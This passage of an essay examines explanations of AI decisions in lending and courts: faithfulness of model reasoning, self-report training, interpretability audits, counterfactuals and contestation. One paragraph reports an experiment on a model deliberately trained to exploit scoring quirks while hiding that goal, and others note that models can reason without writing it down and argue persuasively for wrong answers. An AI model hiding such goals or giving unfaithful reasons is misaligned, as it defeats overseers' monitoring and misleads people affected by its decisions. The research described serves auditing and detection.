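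These tests are severe because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in the same year that written reasoning is more trustworthy when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, because the text then has to contain the work. That seems right, but it is less reassuring as models improve. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

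Suppose a lender asks a language model to assess loan applications and give reasons. If the model marks someone down because of a foreign name, the reasons it gives may be about debt and may be perfectly good ones, so a person who reads only the text would find nothing to object to.

### Training models to describe themselves

Training might make models better at describing their own workings. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o models to choose between pairs of homes, loans or holidays according to randomly chosen weights, such as how much quiet surroundings counted compared with natural light. The models were trained only on example choices and were never given the weights. When asked afterwards how much each factor had counted, they gave fairly accurate answers. Further training on such questions made their answers more accurate, even for kinds of decisions it had not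 covered.

The experiment closely resembles the one in which Morris and colleagues asked people how they had chosen between homes, and it has a similar limitation. It tests the easiest case, in which a model combines a handful of stated factors in a weighted sum. The results don't show that a model could report an influence like the position of an answer in a list.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a possible reason why self-reports work for some things and not for others. They found that a model can put a limited set of its internal representations into words and use them in flexible reasoning, while much more of its processing is automatic. If that is correct, training could improve a model's reports about those representations but do little for its reports about the automatic processing, which seems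 to include the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The Continuity Project's *By Construction* briefly describes two newer methods that do more to encourage accurate descriptions. With natural language autoencoders, one model summarises in words what it finds in another, and a third model tries to reconstruct the original from the summary alone. A good reconstruction shows that the summary carried real information, but the summary could still contain false statements if the third model ignores them or has learned to read them as a kind of code. Introspection adapters are small additions to a model's weights that make it state what later training has taught it. They could help an examiner learn what a lender's own training has added to a general-purpose model, though the model's statement would need further testing before it counted as a finding.

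### What developers, regulators and borrowers can use

Developers have benefited most from these tools so far. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks to immediate safety work. One task is to investigate why Claude models behaved badly in real incidents, including cyber attacks on real systems. Debugging deployed models in this way does not require a complete explanation. A team that suspects a particular cause can look for the matching features, suppress them, and see whether the behaviour goes away.

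Lindsey and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known quirks of the program that scored its answers in training, without revealing it. For example, the program gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Inside the model, a feature for these quirks was active in every one of 100 ordinary conversations. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent.

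In an earlier exercise with a model of this type, three of four teams of investigators discovered the hidden goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, failed. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the exercise does not show how much access to the weights contributed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons also help an auditor find hidden behaviours, but that they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

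A regulator would first need access to the weights, or a lender willing to run the tests. These tests are most promising for characteristics that the model infers and nobody enters. An examiner can change the sex on an application form and run the model again, but if a network like Nubank's infers a customer's origin from hundreds of card payments, there is no single entry to change. The examiner could instead use a probe to find out whether the activations carry that information, then remove the pattern and count how many decisions change. The same pattern might also carry information about income, so the changes might not all be due to origin.

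In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks studied language models that screened job applications. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, the models recommended men and women, or Black and white candidates, for interview at rates that differed by up to 12 percentage points. Instructions not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this, and the models' written reasoning did not mention race or sex. Karvonen and Marks then located the patterns for race and gender in the activations of open models and neutralised them while the models ran. The gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points, with little loss of performance on other tasks.

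These were general-purpose models in a simulated hiring process, not an employer's live system. The other experiments also used language models and image classifiers, not a bank's credit score or a platform's feed. Nubank's credit model and X's ranking model are transformers too, so their engineers could apply the same techniques, but it is unclear how informative the results would be. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and most people recognise a text about Texas. A feature of a customer's transactions might be a combination of amounts, shops and dates that nobody has a word for, or it might be a pattern that a loan officer would understand at once, such as spending that rises sharply before each payday.

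A refused borrower cannot use these methods directly because they have neither the weights nor the equipment, so the bank would have to trace the decision for them. The duty to give reasons applies to every applicant, and a method that yields a satisfying account for a quarter of cases cannot meet it, though later methods may do better than the one from 2025. The model can generate a paragraph explaining its decision for every applicant with almost no effort, so the bank may be tempted to put that paragraph in the letter. The bank should at least check it first by rerunning the application, as it would with any other explanation.

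## Which explanation answers which demand?

Rerunning an application can confirm that an explanation is true, but a true explanation may still be useless to the person who asked for it. If a lender refuses someone because its file wrongly lists a missed payment, that person gains little from learning that lower debts would also have got them the loan.

### Recourse

Counterfactual explanations suit recourse best, because they state a change that would lead to approval. The toy lender's refused applicant, who has an income of €30,000, debts of €20,000 and one missed payment, would get the loan with about €6,670 less debt.

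The applicant learns from this what has to change but not how to change it. Huang and Grote cite a 2021 objection by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues that most searches for counterfactuals treat the features as independent, although one often affects another. Suppose the applicant earns €10,000 more and uses a third of it to pay off debt. With x = 4 and d = 1.67, the score is exactly 1 and the lender approves. A search that changes one feature at a time would have set the requirement at €20,000 more income. Karimi and colleagues recommend searching for actions instead, using a model of how a change in one feature affects the others, but the lender has to get that model right.

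Good instructions can also be hard to follow. Only about 7 percent of people who enrolled in the Apple Card programme had received the card by March 2021, though others may still have been working through the steps.

### What counts as a mistaken decision?

An applicant who contests a refusal has to show that it was a mistake, which is difficult if nobody has said what a mistake would be. Freiesleben and colleagues define it by the lender's own aims. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x would repay, and let τ be the probability that the lender requires applicants to exceed. There are then three decisions to compare:

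normatively correct decision: approve if y = 1

epistemically correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability, and x̃ is the information about the applicant in the lender's file, which may be wrong.

The normatively correct decision is the one the lender would make if it could see the future. It is correct only relative to the lender's goal of lending to people who repay, so it can still be morally objectionable. The epistemically correct decision makes the best use of the features the lender considers. It can turn out badly, since a borrower with a 95 percent chance of repaying may lose their job. The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the model estimates badly or the borrower's file contains errors.

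A refused applicant can hardly prove that y was 1, so most will have to argue that their true features justified approval.

### Why a strange explanation proves so little

In 2018 Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguished two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can tell what rule it follows, and nonintuitive if people know the rule but cannot see why it should predict anything. Burrell's spam filter, which gives a large weight to the word "our", is nonintuitive but not inscrutable. Explanation methods help with inscrutability, but people still have to use their own intuitions about the world to judge whether the rule makes sense. Selbst and Barocas saw combining explanation with intuition as the way explanations could help someone challenge a decision.

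Freiesleben and colleagues tested how much this helps an applicant. In one of their examples, a model trained on German credit data refused someone who had asked for 1,344 marks. The counterfactual explanation was that it would have approved a loan of 1,382 marks, and LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances. Something is plainly wrong with this model, which was also less accurate on the test cases (about 68 percent) than approving everybody would have been (about 70 percent). But the explanation doesn't show whether the lender should have approved the smaller loan or refused the larger one.

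They also construct a case in which everything about the true probabilities is known. In lending terms, suppose that x is an index of savings between 0 and 1, that the true probability of repayment equals x, and that the lender requires more than 50 percent. The model's estimate rises twice as fast as it should up to x = 0.5 and then falls:

| Savings index x | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
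|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | refuse | approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | approve | approve |
| 0.65 | 65% | 70% | approve | approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual explanation that someone at 0.26 would have got the loan. The applicant rightly objects that the two are practically the same and should get the same decision, but the model's mistake was to approve the person at 0.26, so both should have been rejected.

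At 0.60, LIME correctly shows that more savings lower the estimate. This conflicts with the sound intuition that savings help, so some of the estimates must be wrong, even though every decision in that area is correct.

Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, have a similar weakness. An anchor is a short rule that nearly always determines the model's decision in similar cases, whatever their other features. On the German data, a model refused all 83 training applicants who wanted a loan of more than 31 months and had a certain type of current account balance. Suppose an expert is sure that people with enough savings should get such loans, and ten of the 83 have enough. Then the model was wrong about those ten, but they could have relied on the expert's rule without the anchor, and the other 73 gain nothing from it.

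Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts show at most that there is an error somewhere near the applicant, and only if the intuition is correct, which is often not the case. For example, a lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only one can legally sign the contract, and a very high income may not make a loan safer if it comes from unstable self-employment.

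### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three other kinds of evidence do better: wrong information in the file, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts the model did not use.

Wrong information is the clearest case. Suppose the toy applicant paid on time but the lender recorded the payment as missed. With the true value, m = 0, the score is 1 instead of −1 and the lender approves the loan. The applicant only has to prove the payment, for instance with a bank statement, and does not have to show that the network is good or that they would have repaid. To resist, the lender would have to argue that its own model is unreliable, which would be awkward.

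To use this evidence, applicants need to see their file, because errors often come from sources they know nothing about, such as the court record of someone with the same name. They also need to know whether correcting an error would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which would let an applicant run the model on a limited number of altered inputs.

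The argument from disagreement uses predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender repeats its whole training procedure 100 times, varying choices that it could just as well have made differently, such as the random starting weights. For one applicant, 70 of the models refuse and 30 approve. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this person. The general rule is

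chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

The lender has to draw the models at random and without looking at the applicant's data. Otherwise it could select models whose outputs match its own decision.

This seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it. The 30 percent applies before anyone knows which model the lender has picked. Once the lender has refused the applicant, its model must be one of the 70 percent that refuse, and if refusal was correct, that model made no mistake. The split still shows that the lender's method does not settle the case, so a loan officer should review it.

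The last kind, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, concerns facts outside the model's features. Suppose the toy applicant did miss the payment, but only because the bank's direct debit system failed, and the bank has confirmed this by letter. The network has no input for why a payment was missed, so somebody has to read the letter and judge how much it matters. The same applies to a student who has dated drafts of an essay that software flagged as cheating.

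Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that adding facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that predictions make the best possible use of the facts available. A loan officer reading letters may fall well short of that standard, and applicants will send only the letters that favour them. Still, a lender that refuses to look at such evidence has to justify ignoring information it would presumably want.

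The framework holds lenders to standards they chose themselves, so it does not help an applicant who thinks the cut-off is too high or that the lender should not use a certain feature at all. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set these ethical objections aside because others have discussed them at length.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote include such objections and view counterfactuals slightly more favourably. They distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and ask only for the first. An error in a case similar to the applicant's might be enough to start a review.

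Their main example is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for service jobs after a personality test. A useful explanation would have been that a better test result would have got him an interview. He could then have argued that the test picked up his illness, and used reports from earlier jobs to show that it did not affect his work. The statement that a doctorate would have got him the job might have been equally true, but it would not have helped him.

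Contesting a decision usually depends on features that people cannot change, such as race or disability, while recourse depends on features they can change. A single counterfactual from a lender can therefore rarely serve both purposes. The lender may also choose the counterfactual that suits it best, a practice that Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

Sending every relevant counterfactual is not practical either. A rejected black woman might have been accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man, so combinations of characteristics have to be tested too. Three suspect characteristics give 7 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

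Huang and Grote would let applicants put a limited number of questions to the model themselves. The toy applicant could enter their true details, with no missed payment, and see the model approve them. They would then know that the file must contain something else. (For errors of this kind, Huang and Grote think it easier to show people their records.)

The number of questions has to be limited because the answers reveal the model. Near the refused applicant, the toy network behaves like a points score with three slopes and a constant, so someone could work out that part of the formula by asking four well-chosen questions and getting exact scores in reply. Answers of only "approved" or "refused" would reveal less.

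Applicants may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about their habits but not which one could be the cause. They suggest case workers with legal and statistical knowledge, who would learn from earlier disputes which questions are worth asking. This would cost money, and well-off people might be best at using what they learn to game the system. Huang and Grote offer the proposal as a sketch and don't settle how much expense would be reasonable.

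### Justification

A justification for using a model concerns everyone assessed with it, and Huang and Grote place the burden of providing it on the developers and the lender. Experts test the model, and the public is entitled to know that it passed their tests. But in a dispute about a single decision, the applicant has to find the error.

Selbst and Barocas recommended that developers document how they built the model, including what they chose to predict and why. This record can show that a strange rule may be acceptable because it came from a sound process, or that a familiar one resulted from a bad choice. The developers of the hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, for instance, needed to defend their choice of cost as the target.

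Górski wants justification in individual cases too. He compares a bank that buys a credit score with a judge who calls an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but a judge may not simply write that the expert has decided the case. The judge has to connect the opinion with the facts and the law in the judgment. Górski expects a bank to do the same with a score.

He also reports that lawyers who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods did not know how to interpret it. They were used to arguments and evidence, but the output was text with some passages highlighted.

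A refusal in Górski's style might read: "Our records show a missed payment in March and debts of two-thirds of your income. Among past customers with both, one in four defaulted, and we lend only where we expect fewer than one in ten to do so." The applicant can dispute the payment, ask whether the group of past customers was a fair comparison, or object to the limit. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that justifications help people judge both their own result and the system as a whole, and so choose the right place to complain.

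A bank's letter explaining its decision on an application can be convincing and still have nothing to do with what the scoring model computed. Górski thinks language models could draft justifications, with logical rules to keep them from inventing facts. But Turpin and colleagues found that a language model can argue well for a wrong answer, so a bank could use one to defend whatever its scoring model decided. The bank should therefore check the letter's reasons by rerunning the application through the scoring model.

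### Debugging and audit

The weakness of explanations in a dispute matters much less to engineers. An engineer is looking for errors, and if a model rates a loan of 1,382 marks more favorably than one of 1,344, there is an error somewhere nearby. The engineer can examine the training data or retrain the model without knowing which decision was wrong.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, match methods to the people who might use them. They recommend circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders only for developers, and gradient methods and LIME-style approximations for both developers and "validators", such as auditors and compliance officers. They recommend counterfactuals for validators, staff who use the model's output, and people subject to its decisions. They base these matches on what each group could plausibly use, given its knowledge and goals, but the paper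 does not test whether the methods work for them.

For auditors, the guide may put too much weight on explanation methods. An explanation covers one case or summarises many, and a model can be built to produce misleading explanations. The most informative audits compared decisions across thousands of people with an independent measure of what those decisions should have been. Such audits can show that a model treats a group badly without identifying which members it misjudged. Conversely, Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform equally well for every group and still discriminate against a particular applicant.

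### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A loan officer who oversees a model needs to know when to overrule it. The best-known experiments suggest that seeing the model's reasons does not help with this.

In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple formula were better at predicting the model's estimates but did not follow them more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

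In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. The tasks included judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. People and the assistant together could do better than either alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

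These participants were not professionals, and an experienced loan officer may notice more. The findings still count against assuming that an explanation makes someone a better supervisor. An explanation gives reasons for the model's answer, which tends to persuade people that the answer is right. A supervisor also needs signs that the answer may be wrong, such as a warning that the applicant is unlike anyone in the training data, or a note that the decision depends on a single missed payment, which is worth checking.

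Explanations that address a particular fault may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) evaluated explanations about fairness in parole decisions and found that they improved fairness.

### Is reassurance accountability?

Explanations also affect the people whom a decision harms. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin in which 859 British adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked in general, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group got no explanation. They gave their answers on a seven-point scale:

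| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

The researchers consider this good news for courts, because explanations made people feel the process was fair. Feeling treated with respect accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanation and trust.

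The figures for appeals are less reassuring. A general account of how the AI works reduced people's stated willingness to appeal by more than four-fifths as much as the specific explanation did, even though it contains nothing about their own case and so cannot help them judge whether the ruling was right. Most of the effect therefore seems to have little to do with people learning that they would lose an appeal. The study measured what people said they would do in an imaginary case, and real litigants with money or freedom at stake may be harder to placate.

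An invented example shows why the number of appeals is a poor measure of success. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and that every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds:

| Explanation | Appeals against correct rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | Total appeals | Errors left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 60 | 600 | 40 |
| Reassuring | 405 | 45 | 450 | 55 |
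| Informative | 360 | 80 | 440 | 20 |

The reassuring explanation makes everyone less likely to appeal, while the informative one helps people see whether they have a case. Both reduce the court's workload by about the same amount, but the reassuring one leaves almost three times as many errors uncorrected.

*Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports that the justice system currently judges AI by operational efficiency and not by whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. A court that looked only at its workload could not distinguish AI that helps those people from AI that doesn't. The article covers the Nuffield Foundation's review, *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026).

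Accountability in Bovens's sense depends on a forum, and for most individual decisions the forum learns of a mistake only if somebody complains. An explanation that discourages people from complaining can therefore reduce accountability even if it is true. Reassurance is harmless, and even kind, when the decision was correct, but the person writing the explanation usually does not know whether it was.

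*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that public authorities write refusal letters that explain the decision and then tell the person what evidence they would need to succeed on appeal. AI could make such letters cheap to write for each case. A lender could likewise add to its explanation, "If you made this payment on time, send us the bank statement and we will decide again."

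Some people will object to the system itself, and no explanation of a single result can answer them. The title of a 2025 case study on predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, expresses this view. These people demand justification, and a police force can meet that demand only by defending its use of the system or giving it up.

For a lender's model, the six demands call for quite different material:

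| Demand | Who asks | What suits it best | What this cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Refused applicants | Counterfactuals that allow for how one change affects another | Whether the refusal was correct |
| Contestation | Applicants and their advisers | Access to the file, questions to the model, comparison with retrained models, a chance to submit new evidence | Whether the applicant would have repaid |
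| Justification | Applicants, courts, the public | Reasons for the target, features and cut-off, with test results | Whether the model was right about a particular person |
| Debugging | Engineers | Feature attributions, counterfactuals, circuit tracing | Which past decisions the lender should reverse |
| Audit | Regulators, researchers, journalists | Tests on many cases, compared with an independent measure of the right result | Which individuals the model misjudged |
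| Oversight | Loan officers and supervisors | Warnings about unusual cases, and decisive facts to check | Errors in cases that look ordinary |
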